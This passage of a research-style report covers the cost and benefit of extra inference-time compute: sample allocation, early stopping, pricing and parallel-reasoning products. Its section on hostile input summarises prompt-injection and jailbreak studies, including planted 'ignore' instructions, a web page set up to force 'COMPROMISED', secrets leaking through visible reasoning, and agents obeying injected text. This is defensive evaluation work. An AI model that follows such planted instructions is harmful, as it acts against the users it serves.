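| Never right | 13% | 1 | 0 |
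| Worsening | 3% | 6.5 | −4 points |
| Improving | 28% | 22.4 | +38 points |

Less than 1% of the questions here followed no clear trend. Only the improving questions benefit from many samples. They raised accuracy on the whole test by about 10.6 points, while the worsening ones lowered it by about 0.1. The improving questions raise the best common budget, so all the others get too many samples. With a separate budget for each question, the average here could be about seven samples, a fifth of the common budget.

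The mix depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason at length, more samples lowered accuracy on 11% of the same problems, by 12 points on average.

These figures probably exaggerate the practical waste, because accuracy curves flatten near the top and the best common budget is defined as the one with the highest accuracy. If accuracy is 80.0% with 20 samples and 80.1% with 100, the best budget is 100, but few users would use five times the compute to gain a tenth of a point. A smaller common budget would avoid much of the waste without any method for telling questions apart.

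### A small allocation by hand

Suppose a system has 20 samples to spend on four questions, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. The right answer makes up 95% of samples on question A, 70% on B, 55% on C and 20% on D. An equal split gives each question a vote among five samples.

Someone who knew these percentages could do better by taking one sample per question, then adding the remaining 16 in pairs, each to the question where it raises accuracy most. Adding pairs keeps the number of votes odd, which avoids ties. The first pair goes to B, where a vote of three raises accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4%. The second also goes to B, for a gain of 5.3 points, and the third goes to A, for 4.3. The eighth and last pair goes to C, for 1.8 points. D gets no extra samples because a vote of three would lower its accuracy from 20.0% to 10.4%.

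| Question | Right answer's share | Equal split | Using the percentages | Using only the vote split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 70% | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 55% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 20% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Average accuracy | | 62.2% | 67.7% | 63.2% |

Li and Long prove a general version of this procedure, called water-filling because water poured into connected vessels settles at one level. Their rule works with the upper bound they proved on the vote's chance of error,

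(m − 1) × e^(−sn),

where m is the number of possible answers, n is the number of samples, and s is larger the further the right answer is ahead. One more sample lowers this bound by about s(m − 1)e^(−sn). The rule adds samples to each question until that reduction has fallen to the same level everywhere, and gives the minimum of one sample to questions where a wrong answer leads or where even the first extra samples would do too little.

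On the four questions above, the rule gives about 4, 14, 1 and 1 samples. C gets only one because extra samples lower the bound very slowly when the two answers are nearly tied. Rounded to odd numbers (3, 15, 1 and 1), this allocation has an average accuracy of 67.3%, almost as high as that of the best allocation.

Nobody knows the percentages in advance. A system can estimate how the votes split but, as Bahuguna found on GPQA, agreement can be a poor guide to whether the leading answer is right. A system that used only the vote splits would treat D as a question that the model gets right 80% of the time and give it five samples, as the last column shows. Its accuracy would be 63.2%, which is one point above the equal split instead of 5.5 points above.

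Li and Long tested a practical version with Qwen2.5-7B on 659 school-level problems. This version drew three samples per question, estimated the split from them and then allocated the rest. With an average budget of nine samples, it made 42 errors, compared with 44 for a plain vote of nine, and used 6% fewer tokens. With an average budget of five, most of which went to the three opening samples, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for a plain vote of five.

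Three samples are also a poor guide to the split. In the example, all three would agree 37% of the time on B and 26% of the time on C, so the system would often confuse a question worth 11 samples with one worth five.

### Deciding before sampling

LANBO, Wang and colleagues' method for countering overscaling, predicts the best number of samples for a question before the model generates any text. As the model processes the question, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, reflecting the text up to that point. A small network for each layer makes a prediction from the last token's list. LANBO then averages these predictions, giving more weight to the layers that were most accurate on a separate set of questions.

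The networks learn from 5,000 questions with known answers, half of them mathematics problems spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. Unlike the vote split, the known answers show which kinds of question the model never gets right, so LANBO can learn to use only one sample on them. Its predictions are still rough. On a scale of 128 samples, the average error was mostly below 13 in mathematics and around 19 in other subjects.

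Even so, on Qwen3-4B the method kept accuracy within a point of the best common budget on all seven tests, and it cut the time by between 21% (AIME 2024) and 60% (MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test). These savings account for the time spent training the networks. A company would have to retrain them for each new model.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the simpler decision of whether to hold a vote at all. The study tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full precision and compressed to 4 bits to save memory. Each model answered once at temperature zero and then five more times for a vote.

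Voting replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions, and a wrong first answer with a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. It lowered the compressed Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

A gate uses the first answer to determine whether the model should generate more. One version used only the average gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens. Another combined 12 measurements, including question length and the spread of the token probabilities. If a share q of the questions goes to a five-answer vote that includes the first answer, the model generates an average of 1 + 4q answers per question instead of 5. For the uncompressed Qwen model, the gate skipped 86% of the votes, which reduces the average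 to 1.56 answers.

The saving in compute is well supported, but the effect on accuracy isn't. The gates kept about 98% to 99% of the accuracy of always voting, with the lower ends of the uncertainty ranges between 76% and 86%. Yang and colleagues also chose each gate's threshold on the same questions they used to score it.

The gates are compared with an ideal gate that always picks whichever of the two methods got the question right. This ideal gate was between 9% and 74% more accurate than always voting. No real gate can be expected to come close, because some of that advantage is luck. If two methods each had an independent 50% chance of answering correctly, picking the better result afterwards would score 75%.

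### Stopping early

A vote can sometimes end early with no risk of changing the result. In a vote of nine between two answers, the first answer to get five votes has won. On a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, this takes 5.6 samples on average. When the split is 55% to 45%, it takes 7.5.

Stopping even sooner saves more compute, with a small risk that another answer would have overtaken the leader. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws samples one at a time and stops when the probability that the leading answer will stay ahead reaches a threshold, usually 95%. Li and Long tested a simpler rule that stops when one answer leads by three votes, or after nine samples. With Qwen2.5-7B on school-level problems, this rule was as accurate as a vote over 17 samples and used 21% of the tokens.

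Drawing samples one at a time makes users wait. Zheng and colleagues compared Adaptive-Consistency with a vote over 64 samples on four Qwen3 models and found that accuracy hardly changed and total tokens fell by 28% to 67%. But the longest run of tokens written one after another became 11 to 22 times as long. Drawing samples in batches of eight was a compromise that used 2% to 30% fewer tokens than the vote and made the longest run about four to six times as long.

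Drawing fewer samples can take longer if they are not drawn in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that 128 parallel samples on one GPU take only two to three times as long as one sample. In their tests with Qwen3-4B, Adaptive-Consistency took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as the standard vote, even though it drew fewer samples.

A system with a checker can stop when it has a sample that scores well enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OptScale*, calculate how many samples that takes. The formula is the one for coverage, with F, the chance that one sample scores below the target, as the failure rate. The chance that at least one of N samples reaches the target is at least a chosen level α when

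N ≥ log(1 − α) / log(F).

For a 90% chance (α) that at least one sample reaches the target, the system needs four samples if each has a 50% chance of reaching it, 11 if each has a 20% chance, and 114 if each has a 2% chance.

The software estimates F by drawing about a third of the maximum number of samples, fitting a bell-shaped curve to their scores and calculating F from the curve. It updates the estimate as more samples arrive and stops when it has drawn enough. A second version starts from typical scores predicted by a small model, which was trained on about 4,500 mathematics problems. In an example with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, that version scored 94.6% with about 76,000 tokens per problem, while best-of-64 scored 94.0% with about 175,000.

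OptScale is subject to the checker's mistakes because its formula concerns the chance of a high score, not of a right answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the AIME 2025 problems with best-of-64 or with OptScale, yet OptScale cut its tokens by about 60%, so every early stop came on a problem the model failed to solve. Stopping early makes sense when the model can't solve the problem, but a user would see only that the search had ended normally. On AIME 2024, where the same model solved 13.3% of the problems, OptScale saved almost no tokens.

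For another small model on school-level problems, raising the target score from 0.80 to 0.99 used about 2.5 times as many tokens, while the gain in accuracy levelled off.

### Watching unfinished attempts

Parallel-Probe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, runs all the attempts side by side. At fixed intervals, every 500 tokens in their data, the software interrupts each attempt's reasoning, prompts for an answer, and then lets the reasoning continue from where it stopped. The answers form a grid with one row per attempt and one column per check.

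Two rules use the grid. If the majority answer stays the same for a set number of checks, the software stops all attempts and returns that answer. If one attempt disagrees with the majority for a set number of checks in a row, the software drops only that attempt. Neither rule applies during a warm-up of about a dozen checks, because early answers are unreliable. Removing the warm-up lowered the smallest model's average accuracy on two competitions from 25.8% to 23.5%.

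On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead when the attempts had reached 31% of the length of the longest one. A system couldn't reliably stop that early, because the leading answer can still change and the eventual winner is known only after the final vote. Parallel-Probe shortened the longest attempt by about a third, rather than the roughly two-thirds implied by the 31% figure.

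The accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 68.6% to 63.2% when each attempt stopped as soon as its own answer had settled, but only to 68.5% with Parallel-Probe, which looks at all the attempts together. The method's largest drop was from 72.5% to 68.1%, for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. Like a majority vote, it fails when the majority answer is wrong.

All of these figures come from replaying recorded attempts. A live system would also have to spend compute on the interruptions and manage dozens of attempts that end at different times.

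The table compares the savings. Accuracy changes are averages over several tests for Adaptive-Consistency and Parallel-Probe, and ranges of single-test results for LANBO and OptScale.

| Method | What it looks at | Compared with | Saving | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANBO, Qwen3-4B | The question | Best common vote | 21–60% of time | −0.8 to +0.3 points |
| Gate | One answer | Vote of 5 | 36–79% of answers written | Small loss, very uncertain |
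| Adaptive-Consistency | Agreement so far | Vote of 64 | 28–67% of tokens | At most −0.1 points |
| OptScale | Checker's scores so far | Best of 8 to 64 | 23–45% of tokens, by model | Within about 3 points |
| Parallel-Probe | Unfinished answers | Vote of 64 | 22–26% of tokens, 31–36% of the longest chain | −1.9 to +0.5 points |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods because each method is measured against a different baseline. Halving a vote of 64 still leaves 32 samples, more than six times as many as a plain vote of five. It is fairer to compare each method with a plain vote that uses the same number of tokens. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for their two smallest models on AIME 2024 and 2025, and Parallel-Probe was more accurate.

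## Misleading and hostile input

Most of the tests so far use questions written by people who wanted a right answer. A distracting detail in an ordinary question can mislead a model by accident, but an attacker writes text to mislead it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read while working for someone else. An email might contain a line telling an automated assistant to forward its owner's messages, and the assistant might obey it while summarising the inbox. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model breaks its own rules.

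Longer reasoning could make a model either less or more likely to follow an instruction that came from a web page and not from the user. It gives the model more chances to identify where the instruction came from, but also more chances to generate a reason to follow it.

### Evidence that reasoning protects

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different reasoning efforts, without training the models to resist them. At each effort level they measured attack success, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

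In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an instruction to ignore everything between two markers, followed by a question such as 74 + 98. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and succeeded if the model answered 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model answered a factual question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

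On the arithmetic tests, the attack success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, whether the attacker filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour or had another language model write the attacks. It also reached zero in most settings of the web page test. Longer reasoning helped less against attackers with direct access to the model's weights, who could still succeed with enough effort.

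Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five effort levels it was using. They looked for 20 successful attacks per level, and the researchers tried each attack at the other four levels.

| | Lowest effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
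| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly halved the chance that an attempt would succeed, from about 9% to 4%. With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Where reasoning did not help

Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule more reliably, but it does not settle what an unclear rule forbids, and it gave little protection in such cases. An automated attacker that reworded requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the model's rules may allow a request once its harmful intent is removed.

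In some arithmetic tests, attack success rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. With very little reasoning, the model apparently could not do the original task or follow the attacker's instruction to multiply the answer by seven. Comparing only low effort levels could therefore suggest that reasoning makes a model less safe, even though attack success falls at higher levels.

Attackers could also get a model to reason less, and this worked better against o1-mini than o1-preview. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length, at every effort setting except the lowest. Raising the setting still helped on average, so this pattern resembles the earlier finding that long chains accompany random errors without necessarily causing them.

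Extra compute also gave little protection against images altered to fool a model. The attacks' success rate against a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39%, even at the highest effort shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra compute protects a model only if its training has prepared it to make sense of inputs like the attacked ones.

The researchers tested part of this idea on three related models, one with no training on altered images, one with some and one with heavy training. They attacked each model with and without a written instruction to disregard any text in the picture, and scored how unlikely the attacker's chosen reply was, so a higher score means more resistance to the attack. After 300 rounds of attack, the instruction had raised the score from 12.4 to 21.1 for the heavily trained model and from 7.0 to 7.2 for the partly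 trained one. The attack succeeded against the model with no such training when it had the instruction, and that model scored 2.0 without it.

McDonald and colleagues also retrained only the image-reading part of a reasoning model. On an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the snout was absent and answered wrongly. As with the visual puzzles, longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the picture.

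### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI assumed in its tests that attackers see only the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption with 12 open models, using budget forcing to set the reasoning length between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

With the reasoning hidden, the results largely agreed with OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Over the same range, the share of attacks in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from 60% to about 80%. The prompts included the rule, such as not following instructions in the data. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests.

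The researchers then counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the forbidden material, whatever the final answer was. On planted instructions, the success rate of one model's defence fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. If every token has a chance p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

The chance of a leak follows the coverage formula, with leaks in place of right answers. If the probability p of a leak at each token is one in 10,000, a chain of 100 tokens leaks about 1% of the time and a chain of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time.

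How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues note that someone who plants an instruction usually cares about the final output, so a model that repeats the instruction while reasoning and then ignores it has done little harm. But passwords and instructions for doing something dangerous are exposed as soon as they appear in visible reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning is not a complete solution, because some models use tools while they reason. When Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls inside their reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this shows only that the problem can arise. People can also extract hidden reasoning, as participants in a public contest did at least ten times with both o1-preview and o1-mini.

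Wu and colleagues did not test voting or best-of-N. Voting made models worse at judging some altered solutions. It could help against an attack only if the model resists in most of its runs.

### Agents that read planted instructions

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how often the same attack succeeds when repeated on the same agent. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work and travel. For each task, they replayed an agent's recorded actions up to the moment it first read a planted instruction. They then ran the agent from that point to the end of the task, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it.

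Some situations are dangerous every time and others only sometimes. The researchers therefore calculated V, the share of the variation that is already fixed when the agent reads the instruction. V is the variance of the attack's success rate across situations divided by a(1 − a), where a is the average success rate. Bay and Yearick used the same ratio for samples. V is 1 if the agent obeys every time in half of the situations and never in the rest, and 0 if it obeys half the time in every situation. A high V means that the failures are mostly systematic, and a low V means that they are mostly random.

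| Agent and tasks | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning | V without reasoning | V with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four kinds | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and chat | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Reasoning made the two Qwen3 models safer but made Nemotron and Gemini much less safe, so its effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. One weakness of the comparison is that all four agents started from situations that Qwen3-8B had reached without reasoning, so Nemotron and Gemini continued from another model's actions.

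Reasoning lowered V for all four agents, although the drop for Gemini was within the uncertainty range. This is the reverse of the results on easy questions, where higher effort removed random errors and left the systematic ones. To see when the outcome became fixed, Jia and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning on banking tasks at several points and continued from each cut. The share of the variation already fixed rose from 66% when the agent read the instruction to 78% after 30% of the reasoning and 87% after 70%.

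Reasoning had the largest effect when the planted text was written to look like a message from the user, so the agent had to choose between two requests that both seemed legitimate. It had less effect when the text was an explicit instruction to ignore earlier instructions, even though the agent reasoned for about as long.

### Why one run is a poor measure

Tests of planted instructions usually run each task once. Without reasoning, two runs of the same task had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases for the Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama models. With reasoning, the figure was 65% to 94%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent either way, at 77% without reasoning and 81% with it.

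The table shows why agreement falls. If an attack succeeds with probability p in a given situation, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average over all situations is 2a(1 − a)(1 − V), which for Qwen3-8B is 4% without reasoning and 17% with it. With reasoning, a tester would need 3 to 11 runs to have a 90% chance of finding a task's more likely outcome on three of the four kinds of task, and 17 runs for Nemotron.

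Chance affects both runs in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, installs a new defence that does nothing, and runs them again. If the two runs typically agree on 65% of attacks, about 35 attacks will have a different outcome the second time. Around 17 will seem to have been stopped by the defence, and about as many will seem to have started working. These changes rarely cancel exactly, and the total number of successful attacks will differ by six or more about a third of the time. With 90% agreement, that would happen about 8% of the time.

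Jia and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. The standard deviation of overall attack success between runs was only 0.5 to 3.4 points, so one run per task is enough to detect a change like Nemotron's. But on the travel tasks, reasoning lowered attack success against Qwen3-8B by just 4.6 points, and 14% of single-run comparisons showed an increase. Developers also use single runs to label examples when they train or test software that watches for attacks, and in some settings up to 21% of those labels recorded the less likely outcome.

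### Results for newer models

*Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 study, reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on the first attempt 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. The direction agrees with OpenAI's early results, but the drop from low to high effort is only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance in a single set of runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares results with reasoning on and off for two other models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The tests come from the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows attack success without Anthropic's separate software for detecting injections. The numbers in brackets are the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

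| Test | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 3.61% (29 of 40) |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7 of 40) | 0.15% (4 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 84.94% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |
| Using a computer's screen | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |
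| Using a computer's screen | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 4.86% (7 of 14) |

Reasoning lowered attack success in four of the six comparisons. The clearest gain was Sonnet 5's against the stronger attacker, where the success rate halved, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The results for Opus 5 are harder to interpret. In the earlier coding test, a safety filter sent 57% of its answered requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the Opus 5 row for that test partly measures the older model. In the screen test, all 100 successful attacks without reasoning came from four scenarios.

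An adversary can also repeat attempts, so a low success rate on the first attempt can understate the risk. In another Gray Swan test, with reasoning on, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 rose from 0.4% after one attempt to 4.8% after 15. For Fable 5.1, it rose from 0.1% to 1.0%.

The system card also corrects a mistake in earlier ones. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", but a change in the default settings had left reasoning on, so both versions of the agent in those earlier comparisons could reason.

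## Price, waiting time and products that reason in parallel

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge for every token the model reads and, at a higher rate, for every token it writes. Taking more samples and reasoning for longer both add written tokens, so they cost about the same if the total number of tokens is the same. However, only the samples can run in parallel to save time.

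### What the tokens cost

In late November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Willison (2026) gives the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2 in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

Suppose a user asks Astra a question about a 10,000-token contract, and Astra writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer on each attempt. One attempt costs 8 cents for reading and 20 cents for writing, or 28 cents in total. Sixteen separate attempts cost $4.48.

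All 16 attempts read the same contract, so the server can process it once and reuse the result, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to save a prompt for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to reuse it. Reading the contract then costs 10 cents for the first attempt and 0.4 cents for each of the others, or 16 cents in total instead of $1.28. Writing still costs $3.20, so the 16 attempts cost $3.36, or 12 times as much as one. When the question is short, caching saves little, and 16 attempts cost almost exactly 16 times as much as one.

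The table compares this with two other ways of using the same model. In the third row, the model reads the contract and the 16 answers in a final call and writes another 5,000 tokens. The waiting times are based on an output speed of 100 tokens a second and attempts of equal length, and they exclude the time the model takes to read the prompt.

| Setup | Tokens written | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
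| One attempt | 5,000 | $0.28 | 50 seconds |
| 16 attempts in parallel | 80,000 | $3.36 | 50 seconds |
| 16 attempts, then one merge | 85,000 | $3.69 | 100 seconds |
| One long chain | 80,000 | $3.28 | 13 minutes 20 seconds |

Whether the extra attempts are worth the money depends on how much a right answer is worth. In the earlier voting example, five samples raised accuracy from 76% to 80.5%. At these prices, a vote of five costs $1.12 per question, 84 cents more than a single attempt. Over 100 questions, the user pays an extra $84 for 4.5 more right answers, or about $19 each, which is worth paying for a legal opinion but not for a restaurant recommendation.

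These sums assume that the length of an attempt is known in advance, which it rarely is. OpenAI advises customers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens per request for reasoning and the answer together. At Astra's price, a request that uses all 25,000 tokens costs $1.00, and 16 such requests cost $16. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and may get no answer.

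A higher effort setting can also raise the price sharply. Willison gives every new model the same task, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The older GPT-6 Astra cost 25% more per token, but its drawing at max effort cost 63.21 cents because it used far fewer tokens. These are single runs of one task, so the exact ratios mean little, but they show that a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer.

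### How long the user waits

Parallel attempts finish together only if they are equally long. Suppose nine attempts in ten take 50 seconds and one in ten takes 150, for instance because the model keeps rechecking its work. A single attempt then takes 60 seconds on average. With 16 attempts, there is an 81.5% chance that at least one is slow, so a system that waits for all of them takes about 130 seconds on average.

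Engineers call slow attempts stragglers, and the simplest remedy is not to wait for them. If the system votes as soon as 12 of the 16 attempts have finished, it finishes within 50 seconds 98% of the time. The customer still pays for whatever the abandoned attempts had written. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy, because on a hard problem the slowest attempts may include the ones that were making progress.

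Memory also limits how many attempts can run at once. As a model writes, the server stores numbers for every token so far to avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 131 kilobytes per token. The contract takes 1.3 gigabytes, and each attempt's own text takes another 0.66. Sixteen attempts need 31.5 gigabytes with separate copies of the contract, or 11.8 if they share one. On a processor with 20 gigabytes free, attempts with separate copies have to run in two batches, which doubles the wait.

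Customers can also pay to shorten the wait. OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice the standard rate. Ultrafast, a quicker service for the GPT-6.2 models, costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The long chain in the table would cost $6.56 in Fast mode and $9.84 in Ultrafast at the current rate. Background requests are discounted by 30% if they finish within two hours and 40% if they finish within eight. The 16 parallel attempts would then cost about $2.02, and the delay is acceptable for work such as grading a test set overnight.

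### OpenAI's pro modes

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a $200 monthly plan that included o1 pro mode, a version of the o1 model that used more compute per question. OpenAI presented improved reliability as the mode's main strength and measured it with pass^4, which counts a question as solved only if all four attempts are right. For programming contests, where people may submit several solutions, OpenAI scored the worst of four samples.

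*Higher Reasoning*, a news report on the launch, gives the results on AIME, the mathematics competition:

| | Right on one attempt | Right on all four |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78% | 67% |
| o1 pro mode | 86% | 80% |

Pro mode gained 8 points on the ordinary measure and 13 on the strict one. If o1 had a 78% chance on every problem, it would have got all four attempts right on only 37% of them, not 67%, so most of its errors must have fallen on a small set of problems. The gap between the two columns shrank from 11 points to 6, so pro mode had fewer problems that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. OpenAI used only the 30 problems of the 2024 competition, though, so the 13 points amount to about four problems.

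OpenAI described pro mode as thinking harder or longer, which leaves unclear whether it extended one chain of reasoning or ran several in parallel. The prices suggest that it used a lot of compute. OpenAI's *o1-pro* lists the developer version at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *o3-pro* lists its successor at $20 and $80 and warns that some requests take several minutes. According to the news report *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*, o3-pro took 129.2 seconds to produce its first token.

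Since GPT-5.6, pro has been a mode that developers can switch on for an ordinary model, separately from the effort level. OpenAI bills all the work the model did to produce the answer at the model's standard token rates. This makes the cost easier to understand, because customers now see a larger number of tokens at the usual price. The earlier price of $600 per million tokens probably covered work that the token count left out.

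OpenAI currently lists GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT as GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price developers pay for Astra without pro mode. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells customers that a typical request in pro mode costs several times more than the same request to plain Astra and takes much longer. OpenAI does not say in its developer guide how many chains pro mode runs or how it combines them. The longer wait suggests that pro mode does more than run ordinary attempts in parallel, since those would finish in about the time of the slowest one. It may run longer chains or several rounds of them.

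### Max and Ultra

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI sold longer reasoning and parallel agents as separate settings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes "max" as giving one model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. The "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, which OpenAI says uses more tokens to get stronger results sooner.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
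|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (proving security flaws in software) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

Raschka expected Ultra mainly to save time and to score close to Max, and gains of two or three points are roughly consistent with this. Ultra's agents can divide a task among themselves, whereas parallel samples each do all of it. The time this saves depends on how much of the task they can divide. If 70% of the work can be split evenly and the rest has to run in order, four agents finish in 47.5% of the time that one agent needs, and 16 agents in 34.4%. Going from four agents to 16 saves only another 13% of the one-agent time, and each extra agent also uses tokens to read its instructions and report back.

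OpenAI estimated waiting time and cost by simulation, and warns that real results may vary substantially. It correctly took the waiting time from the main agent and counted the tokens and cost of all the agents. But it simulated the waiting time at its fast service speed and the cost at its regular price, so a customer who paid the regular price would wait longer than the published figures suggest.

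### Gemini Deep Think

Google has been more open about the general method. *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them over time, so it does more than vote among finished answers. Google sold it through a $250-a-month subscription. A related version had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but took hours per problem. The subscriber version was faster and reached bronze level in Google's internal tests.

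In December 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) again credited parallel reasoning for Deep Think's results, which included 45.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with code execution and 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, an ordinary reasoning model set to high effort.

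That comparison overstates what parallel reasoning adds, because the February version runs on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The December version, a closer match for Gemini 3 Pro, led it by 14 points on the puzzles, where running code may also have helped, but by only 3.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The February version's lead also depends on the kind of question. It scored 81.5% on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 14.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with pictures, the scores were 81.5% and 81.0%, in line with the earlier finding that extra reasoning helps least with vision.

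### What each further point costs

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much extra compute can improve these products. It plots Deep Think's score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts, against inference-time compute. The January 2026 version's score rises steadily to about 90%. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies compute by the same factor.

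A steady rise on such a graph means that each further point takes more compute than the one before. If the score goes up by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, each further point takes 10^(1/b) times as much compute. The post gives no units for compute, so the graph doesn't show what Google's points cost. As an invented example, suppose b is 15, a score of 60% costs 28 cents per question, and the price is proportional to compute.

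| Score | Price per question | Extra price per question for the next point | Price of one more right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.28 | $0.05 | $5 |
| 75% | $2.80 | $0.46 | $46 |
| 90% | $28.00 | $4.65 | $465 |

The last column is 100 times the one before it, because a gain of one point means one more right answer per 100 questions, and the user pays the higher price on all 100. The line on the graph stays straight even though the price of each additional right answer rises a hundredfold. It can't stay straight forever, because no score can pass 100%.

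Some real curves are flatter than this one. In the test of visual questions described earlier, GPT-5.5 gained about eight points for nearly a hundred times the cost, or about four points per tenfold increase. If that rate held steady, each further point would cost about 75% more than the last.

A better system can score higher at every level of compute. If b is 15, a new version that scores 15 points higher at the same compute needs only a tenth of the compute to match the old score. Luong and Mirrokni report that the January 2026 version of Deep Think beat the July 2025 version at every level of compute. Their research agent Aletheia scored slightly above 90% with less compute than Deep Think needed for its best result. Aletheia has a checker that reads each candidate solution and accepts it, sends it back for small fixes or starts again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve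 a problem, which saved its users time.

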